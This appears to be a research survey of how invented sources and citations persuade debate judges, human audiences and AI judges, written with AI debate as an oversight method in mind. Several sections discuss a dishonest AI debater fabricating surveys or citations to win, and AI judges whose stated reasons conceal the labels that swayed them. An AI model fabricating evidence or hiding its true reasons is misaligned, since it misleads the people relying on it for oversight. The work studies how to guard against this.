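### Unsourced facts in British Parliamentary debate

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) use the British Parliamentary format. Two teams argue for the motion and two against it, giving eight seven-minute speeches in total. The teams learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate and cannot research it online, because they may use electronic devices only as stopwatches or offline dictionaries. So when a speaker cites a statistic, the judge usually has no document to ask for.

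WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, first compiled for the 2015 championships in Malaysia, told judges how to treat claims they could not check. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021, and the adjudicators of the 2026 championships in Sofia updated it, so the current wording may differ.

The 2015 edition asked judges to think like an "ordinary intelligent voter", an imaginary person who reads newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge. This voter is open-minded and does not fall for deception or logical fallacies. Judges were to give little credit to appeals that rested only on authority. Speakers could use facts that the voter didn't know, but had to "explain rather than cite" them. For most people, mentioning the Laffer curve, a theory about tax rates and revenue, was "equivalent to making some clever sounding noises."

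In the street-light debate, A's claim would gain little from the police survey behind it. A would do better to explain why burglars avoid well-lit streets. The judge would then credit the explanation, because the manual treated an argument as at least somewhat persuasive until another team rebutted it, unless the argument was wildly implausible or contradictory.

A claim that plainly contradicted common knowledge gave an argument weak support at best, so a judge could discount a speaker's denial that Russia is a major oil producer. But judges were not to use specialist knowledge. A criminologist judging the street-light debate who knew that the police survey was invented would have to ignore that knowledge and leave it to the opponents to challenge the survey. Muhammadin, in *Parliamentary Debating*, also argues that it would be unfair and partial for an adjudicator to declare facts true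 or false from personal knowledge.

Opponents could challenge an invented fact by rebutting it in their own speeches or by interrupting the speaker for up to 15 seconds with a point of information. Speakers chose which interruptions to accept but were expected, under the manual, to accept at least one. B might ask which police force carried out the survey, but A could invent an answer to that too. B could not show the judge a document either, because the rules prohibited props.

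Sometimes a team had no chance to reply, for instance when the last speaker explained something in a new way. Judges then had to estimate, as a last resort according to the manual, how well the claim would have withstood a response.

These rules reduced the benefit of inventing a source but not of inventing a fact. Judges assessed reasons partly by how precise and detailed they were, and a dishonest speaker could make up details as easily as references. The listed reasons for the chair to call a speaker to order included talking too long and using props, but not making false statements. The worst likely outcome for a speaker caught inventing a fact was that the argument failed.

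American debaters who cite no source face a similar temptation to invent facts. *Verifying the Accuracy of Information Presented in Debate*, a Touro University textbook chapter, warns that some debaters do this when they are stuck. If the opponent doesn't object, the judge accepts the invented claims as true for the rest of the debate and may decide it on false information.

In an AI debate, the judge loses nothing by discounting bare references if a dishonest debater can freely imitate them. But explanation is a poor substitute when the answer depends on a measurement. There are plausible reasons why street lights might or might not deter burglars, and only the burglary figures can show which effect is larger.

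The rule against judges using specialist knowledge is much less suitable for AI debate. It keeps a contest fair between teams, but the judge of an AI debate is trying to find the right answer. If that judge knows that a survey is fake, ignoring this makes the verdict worse.

### Should the judge read the cards?

Policy debate gives the judge texts to read, but judges and coaches disagree about how much the judge should use them. Part of the difficulty is how fast debaters speak. The 3NR's *How to Never Clip Cards* (2014), a coaching guide, criticises speakers who follow the advice to "be clear on the tags and then spew through the evidence." A judge who hears such a speech can follow the debater's claim about each source but not the quoted text. The guide recommends that speakers slow down until the judge can understand every word.

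The judge can also read the cards after the debate. The National Speech & Debate Association's rules require debaters to provide their evidence at the end if the judge asks for it. Those who favour reading argue that judges cannot weigh evidence they barely heard, and that speakers will exaggerate in their tags if nobody checks them against the texts. When both teams insist that their own card is better, reading the cards may be the judge's only way to choose between them.

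Those who object argue that finding the flaws in a card is the opposing team's job. If the judge decides the debate on a flaw that nobody mentioned, the losing team had no chance to answer it. A judge may also credit a speaker with a good argument that is in a card but that the speaker never explained. WUDC's manual took a similar view of judges' own analysis, warning that where teams have already compared their arguments, "it is problematic for judges to substitute their own."

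In the street-light debate, reading the evidence would help a judge catch some tricks more than others. A judge who reads the sentence about residents feeling safer can see that it does not mention burglary, but reading only the highlighted sentence about the 12% fall reveals nothing about the streets with old lamps. An invented page may look just like a real one. A judge who reads only the cards of the team they distrust will find flaws only on that side.

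When the aim is a correct verdict, it matters less who finds a flaw, so the complaint that the judge is doing the debaters' work is much weaker. But the debaters still can't reply if the judge reads the evidence after the debate. A judge who reads about the 12% fall may take it as proof that the lights worked, and B can no longer point to the other streets. Letting the judge read the evidence before the last speeches would avoid this, but it would make the debate longer.

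How much a judge gains from reading cards also depends on how often the cards misrepresent their sources. The rules set out what debaters must do but don't show how many comply. A researcher could estimate the rate of misrepresentation by comparing a random sample of tournament cards with the original texts. The rules also don't show whether judges manage to ignore an impressive source when told to.

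## Experiments on how cited evidence persuades people

Persuasion researchers have tested for decades whether an audience believes a claim more when it cites a source. They give one group a message that names its sources and another group the same message with the sources removed, then compare how much each group agrees with the claim. Usually nobody replies to the message, so most of these experiments resemble consultancy more than debate.

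Researchers often express the difference as a correlation, r, between the version people received and how much it persuaded them. An r of zero means the two versions worked equally well. If half the audience accepts the claim overall, an r of 0.10 means 55% accept it after the more persuasive version and 45% after the other.

### Naming a source and adding evidence

*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes a 1955 experiment by Cathcart in which two speeches contained the same evidence, but only one named the person or document quoted and gave the place and date. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998) combines 13 comparisons of this kind, with 2,106 participants, and reports a small advantage for naming sources (r = 0.07, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.13). That corresponds to about 53.5% acceptance with sources and 46.5% without.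 The average advantage was no larger in ten further comparisons that also varied other features of the message.

In most of these experiments, the audience probably found the sources credible. Two experiments compared citing a poor source with citing none, and their results conflicted. Luchok and McCroskey (1978) suggested that citing poor sources makes a message less persuasive, but Cronin (1972) found that even sources with low credibility made it more persuasive. Luchok and McCroskey's evidence is weaker, because Stiff (1985) left their experiment out of his review in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* on the grounds that its results were hard to interpret.

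The conflict matters because naming a source could plausibly persuade people for two reasons. They may consider who the source is, so a poor source should hurt the argument, or they may take any reference as a sign that the argument is sound, so even a poor source should help. A debater who invents a source gains either way, because a professor of criminology is as easy to invent as a columnist.

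The experiments measured how far opinions moved, and most of the topics had no right answer to score those opinions against, so the small advantage doesn't show that audiences give sources too much weight.

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader faces, such as whether to use humour or speak faster. For each choice, they calculated the average effect and a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a similar new study would probably fall. The table shows the five choices closest to what a debater does with evidence.

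| Comparison | Effect sizes combined | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence rather than less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Strong arguments rather than weak | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Arguments spelled out rather than left implicit | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Sources named rather than omitted | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Statistics rather than stories | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |

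Only two of the 30 choices have a prediction interval entirely above zero, and using more evidence is one of them. Naming sources helps on average, but in a particular message it could easily have no effect or make the message less persuasive.

A debater who attaches a reference to an argument that is already complete is only naming a source. Debater A's invented police survey also gives the judge a new finding. If the averages carry over to debate, the finding should persuade the judge much more than the name attached to it. But the average for "more evidence" doesn't isolate the effect of a statistic, because its 31 effect sizes come from a mixture of experiments. As Stiff's review describes them, some experimenters added evidence to a message that had none, some added arguments, some replaced general statements with specific data, and one pair added analogies.

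### Statistics and stories

Statistics do not reliably persuade people more than a story about one person does. The average in the table comes from studies that Allen and Preiss reviewed in 1997. A larger, more recent set of 65 comparisons, with 13,113 participants, also shows practically no difference (r = 0.02).

The overall average may hide differences between outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of evidence used in health campaigns, reports that statistics have more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories have more influence on people's intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, likewise found that stories increased intentions to act and perceived risk. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and their effect was stronger, for example,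 when the figures were local.

Emotion also seems to matter. Across 61 papers, anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned people's health or affected them personally, and statistics were more persuasive otherwise. The judge of an AI debate has to form a belief, usually about something that doesn't affect them personally, so both findings suggest that an invented statistic would help a dishonest debater somewhat more than an invented anecdote, except perhaps on medical questions.

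### Telling strong evidence from weak

The persuasiveness of evidence would matter less if weak evidence persuaded people much less than strong evidence. Hornikx and Hoeken (2007), in *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*, tested whether it does with 600 students, half Dutch and half French. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Cultural Differences In The Persuasiveness Of Normatively Strong And Normatively Weak Expert Evidence* (2006), describes the method. The students rated how probable they found various claims, for example that waiters who repeat an order word for word get bigger tips.

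Some claims came with a strong statistic, such as an effect in 78% of 314 people, and others with a weak one, such as an effect in 35% of 46 people. Other claims had the support of a professor in either a relevant or an irrelevant field. Strong evidence of both kinds persuaded the Dutch students more than weak evidence did, but it made no significant difference for the French students.

Yet the French students could tell stronger evidence from weaker when the researchers asked them to. On a five-point scale, they rated the expertise of professors in a relevant field at 3.02 and those in an irrelevant field at 2.61. The Dutch students' ratings were 3.30 and 2.33. The French students also tended to pick the larger sample with the higher percentage as the better proof, but didn't apply this when judging the claims themselves. The researchers suspected that respect for authority explained the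 difference between the countries, but the two groups scored similarly on measures of authoritarianism and preference for expert information.

A judge in an AI debate could make the same mistake. Asking the judge to rate each source before the verdict might draw attention to weak ones, but the French results suggest that a judge can recognise a source as weak and still let it influence the verdict. Some formats also omit the information that the Dutch students used, for example when a policy debater gives only the author's surname and the year.

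### Involvement and knowledge

People who care about a topic respond more to evidence. Stiff combined 31 estimates from 19 publications, grouping them mostly by five doctoral students' ratings of how much each topic would involve the participants, who were college students. The average effect of evidence rose from r = 0.12 for low-involvement topics to 0.18 for moderate and 0.30 for high. The speaker's credibility mattered most at moderate involvement (about 0.25) and little at high involvement (about 0.06), though this comparison used only ten estimates.

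A greater response to evidence is only useful if people respond to its quality. Stiff's estimates mostly concern the amount of evidence in a message, which people can use as a shortcut. He describes an experiment by Chaiken in which involved readers found six arguments more convincing than one. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman objected that readers who had not thought about the arguments might assume that more arguments meant a better case. They kept the number constant and changed the quality, and the involved readers again responded more to the arguments. According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, many studies have found that the more closely people examine a message, the more a strong argument outperforms a weak one.

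A related finding has replicated less well. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that argument quality affected people more if they had a high "need for cognition", a tendency to enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a replication with 2,365 participants as mixed. Strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, and argument quality explained about 3% of the variation in ratings, but need for cognition made no reliable difference.

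Luttrell, Petty and Xu then reproduced the original effect with a revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tried that procedure at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They also found the effect, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated, and the revised procedure did not reliably do better than the earlier one. Recruiting judges who like to think would therefore probably protect only slightly against weak evidence.

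In Stiff's review, knowledge of the subject made little difference to how much evidence persuaded people. The average effect of evidence was 0.21 for topics on which the participants probably knew little, 0.19 for moderate knowledge and 0.25 for high knowledge. Knowledgeable people may understand evidence better but also find more objections to it, and the two effects could cancel. Stiff also describes work by Harte in which people with moderate or high knowledge of an issue applied tests of evidence better than people who knew little. So expertise may help a judge reject bad evidence without changing how much evidence persuades them on average. Expertise helps less with a fabricated citation, because a criminologist can criticise a survey's methods but can't tell from its description whether the survey took place.

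### Precise numbers, charts and equations

Some features make a claim look scientific without adding support. There is less evidence that these features persuade people than their reputation suggests, and a well-known result has failed to replicate.

A debater can write "75%" instead of "most". O'Keefe's *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* treats this as a way of making support more explicit, along with naming sources and spelling out arguments. But O'Keefe and Hoeken had to leave precise quantities out of their 30 message design choices because the available analysis contained fewer than ten effect sizes. There is too little evidence to say with much confidence how far precision alone persuades people.

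Tal and Wansink (2016), in *Blinded with Science*, described a drug to 61 people and showed some of them a bar chart that repeated figures from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the experiment four times with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand the figures slightly better, which would be a good reason for it to affect their opinions.

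Equations may impress people who can't evaluate them. Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge two research abstracts, one of which had an added sentence with an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

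In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), irrelevant neuroscience similarly made poor explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. People with relevant training resisted the cue in both experiments, but the judge of an AI debate will often lack such training.

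### When a second expert replies

Mock trials are closer to AI debate because jurors can hear two experts who disagree. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision on scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court relied partly on opposing experts to protect juries from bad science, much as debate relies on the opposing AI system.

In one mock trial, jurors read a transcript in which a defence expert presented research of higher or lower quality. Some transcripts also included a prosecution expert, who either gave standard testimony or criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either kind of prosecution testimony convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid. They became more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at recognising flawed research.

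General scepticism may look like better judgement if the experimenter tests only flawed evidence. Suppose jurors who hear no opponent accept sound research 70% of the time and flawed research 60% of the time. If half of all research is sound, they judge 55% of it correctly. An opponent who teaches them to spot flaws might leave their acceptance of sound research at 70% and cut their acceptance of flawed research to 30%, which raises their accuracy to 70%. An opponent who makes them doubt everything might cut their acceptance of sound research to 50% and of flawed research to 40%. They would accept less flawed research than before, but their accuracy would still be 55%.

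In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett ran three studies to find out why calling an opposing expert was an ineffective safeguard, and noted that training can improve people's ability to judge scientific quality. The safeguard requires somebody to notice the problem first. In *Making Science Clear in Court*, the Association for Psychological Science asks whether attorneys know enough about good research to cross-examine an expert effectively, or to realise that they should call another one. An AI debater is probably better able than an attorney to notice such problems, at least when it can read the source.

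An opposing expert was more effective in another mock trial, in which 155 people heard invalid testimony about a comparison of hairs in a sexual assault case. When a defence expert explained the limits of the technique, more of them voted not guilty. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts. The defence expert may have succeeded because the criticism was easier to follow, or may just have made jurors doubt the hair evidence more. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment needs a version with valid testimony.

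The mixed results matter for debate because both debaters usually bring evidence. If B shows that A invented its police survey and the judge then distrusts every document, B's genuine quotations from the council's report also become less persuasive. A dishonest debater with little real evidence might even welcome a dispute over sources, because it has less to lose from general distrust.

Even a convincing correction may not remove the effect of a false claim. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 52 effect sizes and 6,878 participants, found that misinformation shifted people's beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations. Correcting it had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation's remaining effect was still large, at 0.75 to 1.06. The remaining effect was larger when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the false claim. A judge who hears about the survey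 and immediately sees why burglars would avoid bright streets may therefore still believe it after B's reply.

A judge in a debate faces a harder task than the participants in experiments on corrections. In those experiments, the original claim is false and the correction is true. In a debate, the correction comes from an opponent who wants to win, and a dishonest opponent can "correct" a true claim. Some resistance to corrections is therefore reasonable when the judge can't check them.

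### How often readers open the sources

Corrections also depend on somebody opening the sources. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded readers' clicks on references in English Wikipedia for a month. About one page view in 300 led to a click, with rates of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. Readers clicked references more often in shorter and lower-quality articles, which suggests that they were often looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said.

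People also rarely click the links in AI-written summaries. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults. Users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary.

A judge who takes the task seriously would presumably check sources more often than people reading an encyclopedia article or a search summary, who don't have to give a verdict. But casual checking would have to increase enormously to deter a dishonest debater. In the earlier example of a spot check with a penalty, fabrication was deterred only when the chance of detection passed 30%. At a rate of one in 300, the dishonest side would still win 49.8% of debates by fabricating a source, so someone has to be assigned to check sources.

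### Persuasion by AI systems

People and language models are about equally persuasive on average. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, although results varied widely between studies. What makes some models more persuasive than others matters more for debate, because training models on a judge's verdicts would encourage whatever persuades the judge.

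Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. In three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, they used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, and conversations with more factual claims tended to change people's minds more. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

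This is the clearest sign in the persuasion research that rewarding an AI system for convincing people could lead it to fill its arguments with unreliable facts. It fits the older finding that adding evidence is one of the few dependable ways to make a message more persuasive. It does not show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. People may be persuaded by the number of claims, and a model that has to produce many quickly may run out of facts it knows well and start to make mistakes. If so, limiting the number of claims in a debate might improve accuracy, and would also leave the opponent fewer to answer.

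However, the participants heard only one AI system, as in a consultancy. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that a single speaker's message becomes slightly more persuasive when it raises an objection and refutes it (r = 0.08 across 42 studies), and slightly less persuasive when it mentions an objection without refuting it (r = −0.05 across 65 studies). But a single speaker can choose an easy objection, while a debater has to face the one the opponent thinks is most damaging.

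Experiments with one speaker cannot predict how a judge will react to hearing both sides. If both debaters make many claims, the advantage may cancel out. If the honest debater makes only claims it can support, the dishonest one may still benefit from making more. A rebuttal might remove all or only some of an invented statistic's effect, or it might lead the judge to distrust both debaters.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving judges the same debate with either a real or an invented survey, and with or without a reply in which the opposing debater calls the survey fake. The reply helps if it lowers belief in the invented survey much more than belief in the real one. If it lowers both equally, a debater with the wrong answer can discredit a real survey just by denying that it exists.

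## Experiments on how citations sway AI judges and human raters of AI answers

Researchers test AI judges much as persuasion researchers test people. They show a judge two answers to a question and ask which is better. Then they add an invented reference to one answer, without changing its content, and ask again. If the verdict changes more often than it does when they repeat the question with the answers unchanged, the reference has influenced the judge. These experiments include no opponent's reply, so they show how a judge treats an unchallenged citation.

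Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fake references swayed both human and AI judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, included a similar test of authority bias in CALM, a benchmark for 12 biases of AI judges. The test uses 150 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4-Turbo invented a source for an answer, either a book with a page number, a web address, or a quotation from a famous person. In one example, both answers do the same calculation correctly, and the weaker one gains a reference to a textbook on basic arithmetic.

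The six judges kept their original verdict in 66% to 87% of cases after the citation appeared. Citations don't explain all of the changes, because AI judges sometimes give different verdicts when they see the same prompt twice. On a larger set of similar questions without citations, ChatGPT repeated its verdict 91% of the time, compared with 66% when a citation appeared, so the citation probably accounts for about 24 percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo repeated its verdict 86% of the time without a citation and 85% with one, so the citation had almost no effect. The same subtraction gives 14 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude 3.5.

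Counting changed verdicts doesn't show whether a judge trusts or distrusts citations, because either would change its verdicts. Ye and colleagues concluded that judges trust citations, and in their case studies a judge gave the fake references as a reason for its choice.

### Newer judges mark down invented citations

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran CALM's tests in October 2026 and found that nearly all judges now react against invented citations.

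In CALM's released file, most citations belonged to other questions, and the better answer always came first. Lukassen and colleagues therefore generated new citations with the same instructions and put the better answer first only half the time. They attached citations to the better answer as well as to the worse one, which reveals the direction of any bias. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

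| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, favoured answers with citations. The five judges from 2026 strongly preferred answers without them. A citation cut an answer's share of their verdicts by 14 to 36 percentage points if it was the worse answer and by 32 to 39 points if it was the better one.

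In the rerun, a citation on the worse answer changed about 12% of GPT-4o's verdicts beyond chance, close to the 14% CALM originally found for that judge. Verdicts in the rerun moved away from the cited answer more often than toward it. Some of the changes that looked like trust in citations in CALM's original results may therefore have been distrust, although the two studies used different citations.

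These judges favour the answer without a citation whether or not it is better, so their higher accuracy when the worse answer has the citation does not show better judgement. If an invented citation were equally likely to be on either answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be right 61% of the time, down from 74% without citations. GPT-6.1 Sol would stay at about 60%, because its gains and losses nearly cancel.

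Lukassen and colleagues did not test how the newer judges treat real sources, so it is unclear whether these judges are too suspicious. Backing the side without a citation was the best policy in the earlier example, where the dishonest side fabricated a source on 90% of questions. The same policy would do badly if the honest side cited a real source and the dishonest side, perhaps deterred by a checker, cited nothing.

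The judges also had good reasons to be suspicious. In one invented quotation, Nelson Mandela explains in 1994 that the last step of a process is for the bird to leave its nest. Some questions are programming tasks or role play, where even a genuine reference would look out of place. The instructions told judges to consider accuracy and relevance, so marking such answers down is arguably correct. Debater A's police survey is much more believable, so a judge that rejects the Mandela quotation might still accept the survey.

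A panel of AI judges would not help much if its members react to the same citations. When a citation on the better answer changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's on the same prompt 60% of the time, compared with 23% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Most biases in the benchmark mainly affected close decisions, but this one also overturned confident ones.

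Citations often moved these models' probabilities without changing the verdict. In the test that put a citation on the worse answer and in three tests of other biases, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. These shifts would not appear in a count of changed verdicts, but they would affect a debater whose training reward is the judge's probability.

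### Citations that make models deny true claims

A judge in a debate also draws on its own knowledge of the subject, and a citation can interfere with that. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) studied this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts combine true and false claims with real and invented citations in equal numbers, and each claim also appears without a citation. Seven models responded to the prompts, and another model with access to the correct labels marked each response as a hallucination (a factual error) or not.

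AuthorityBench measures the errors a model makes when responding to a single claim, not a judge's verdict between two sides, so it cannot show how often a debater would win by adding a citation.

Invented citations raised error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. The increase was 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.2 for Gemma 4 31B and less than 4 for the other three models. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

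Khurana and colleagues attribute these errors to the authority of the citation, but a model that deferred to a citation would accept the true claim attached to it and make fewer errors. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku and 13.9 for Llama. These three models apparently became more likely to reject any cited claim, true or false, much like the newer judges in the rerun of CALM.

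Deference more plausibly explains part of the results for Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models. Invented citations increased their errors on false claims by up to 4.6 points, as they would if the models believed the citations. But errors on true claims rose too, so deference can't be the whole explanation. Invented citations had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2's errors on false claims.

Real citations also made six of the seven models less accurate on true claims, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. That drop is about four-fifths of the effect of an invented citation on the same model, so most of the effect came from adding any citation at all.

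AuthorityBench counts a citation as real if the publication exists, whether or not it supports the claim. Half of the citations come from a different field than the claim, and the real ones attached to general-knowledge claims come from the scientific, medical and legal sets. If a fact about a footballer is credited to a medical journal, a model might object to the source, and the marking model might count that as denying the fact.

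Two results fit this explanation. Error rates on true claims with invented citations were highest for general knowledge, where they reached 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude Haiku. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation, but on 36% of those with a citation from another field.

The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. An invented article in an obscure journal had about as much effect as one in a leading journal, which suggests that the models react more to the presence of a citation than to its apparent quality. The wording mattered more. Opening a prompt with "According to" and a source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models. Giving only the author's name and the year, as policy debaters do, was the safest for six of them.

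Citations did the least harm on legal claims in AuthorityBench, but *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for concern about law. It found that medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, while legal models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones. This problem was worse in larger models.

The two studies test different skills. AuthorityBench's citations contain little more than an author, a venue and a year, so a model can often detect that they don't belong with a legal claim. Molfetta and colleagues used questions that depend on which legal sources still apply and which take precedence. A debater could accurately quote a court ruling but omit that a higher court later overturned it, and a judge would need legal knowledge to notice the omission.

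### Expert labels and the judge's stated reasons

Authority can also come from a label that says who wrote an answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. When labels attributed the first answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answers 44% of the time.

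The "expert" label produced a difference of 18 points, while a label that said only that a human had written the answer produced a difference of 7. With only 100 pairs, the 7-point difference could easily be chance. The labels never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations, which justified its choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

GPT-4o favoured an "expert" label in one study but marked down invented citations in the rerun of CALM. This may be because a reference with an author, title and page number gives the judge details that could look wrong, while "a human expert in the field" fits almost any answer. If so, a debater might gain more from a vague claim to expertise than from a detailed invented source. However, the two studies used different questions, and nobody has compared the two tactics on the same answers.

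Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the work to six judges and more kinds of label, but reported a result for the "expert" label only for GPT-4o. In their explanations, most judges rarely or never mentioned the labels that influenced them. The main exceptions were on factual questions, where Qwen3-235B mentioned the label in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 58% when it described an answer's author as educated or uneducated.

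When Qwen3-235B judged pairs of short stories, swapping the authors' education labels changed how often it chose the first story by 74 percentage points, but it mentioned the labels in only 13% of its explanations. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of bias. It may work better for citations, since a judge in Ye and colleagues' case studies mentioned them openly. A judge can more easily present a reference as a merit than a label about the author, because the reference is part of the answer.

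An appeal to authority can also unsettle a judge without convincing it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) let GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reach a verdict and then challenged it, for example by saying that outside experts disagreed. When the challenge supported the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, and appeals to experts were the most effective kind of challenge.

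In a second version, the challenge supported an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges still changed 19% of their verdicts, but they were no more likely to end up with the supported answer than after a neutral request to reconsider. In an AI debate, this tendency to change verdicts when challenged would help a losing debater, because any reversal would favour it.

### Raters who can open the sources

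All of these experiments add something artificial to an answer, whereas *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studies citations that AI systems included in their own answers. Its main data are 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which researchers chose the better of two AI answers to a scientific question. Both AI systems in each pair had the same retrieved papers, and the human raters could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues asked four AI models to judge the same pairs without access to the sources.

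They measured how many citations each answer contained and how varied those citations were. They measured variety with the Shannon index, which rises as an answer spreads its citations more evenly over more sources. An answer that cites one paper six times scores 0, one that cites three papers twice each scores log₂(3), or about 1.58, and one that cites six papers once each scores log₂(6), or about 2.58.

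A statistical model then estimated how each measure related to the raters' choices, controlling for the other measure, answer length, the age of the sources and how much content was unique to each answer. The table shows how the chance that raters chose an answer changed when its advantage on a measure grew by one standard deviation.

| Rater | More varied citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
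| Human researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 points | No significant effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 points | No significant effect |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 points | −12.8 points |

These results don't mean that researchers dislike references. An answer with more citations but no more variety is mostly citing the same papers again. A citation to a new paper usually increases both the number and the variety of citations, so the two effects partly cancel. Every answer in the analysis had at least one citation, so the data cannot show whether people prefer an answer with a source to one without.

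Results for people were similar in ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 comparisons. Greater variety raised an answer's chances by 11.7 points, and a higher count lowered them by 6.5. Human raters also penalised mismatches between an answer's numbered citations and its reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. The AI judges showed no comparable penalty.

Hou and colleagues then introduced errors into the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the AI judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer that answer. The judges therefore take some account of reference lists, but not always sensibly. Random past years reduced their preference for the answer more than future years did, even though a paper from the future is impossible.

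When Hou and colleagues moved the web links to the wrong titles, the judges' preference fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. This kind of damage is the closest to an unsupported citation, because each title and link looks normal and a judge has to open the link to find that they don't match.

### Why the results differ

The rerun of CALM suggests that current AI judges penalize citations, while Hou and colleagues' AI judges favored variety in them. These findings are compatible because the citations were so different. Those in the CALM rerun were fake, and GPT-4-Turbo had added them to answers that were already complete. In SciArena, the citations run through the text and come from papers that the AI systems had retrieved. A sensible judge could penalize the first kind and reward the second. The judges also differed, since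 Hou and colleagues used older open models.

In the rerun, the two versions of an answer differ only in the citation, so the citation must have caused any shift beyond chance. Hou and colleagues instead compared different answers. They adjusted for length and unique content, but the answers may also differ in accuracy or clarity, and a system that writes clearer answers may also repeat its citations less often. Hou and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations.

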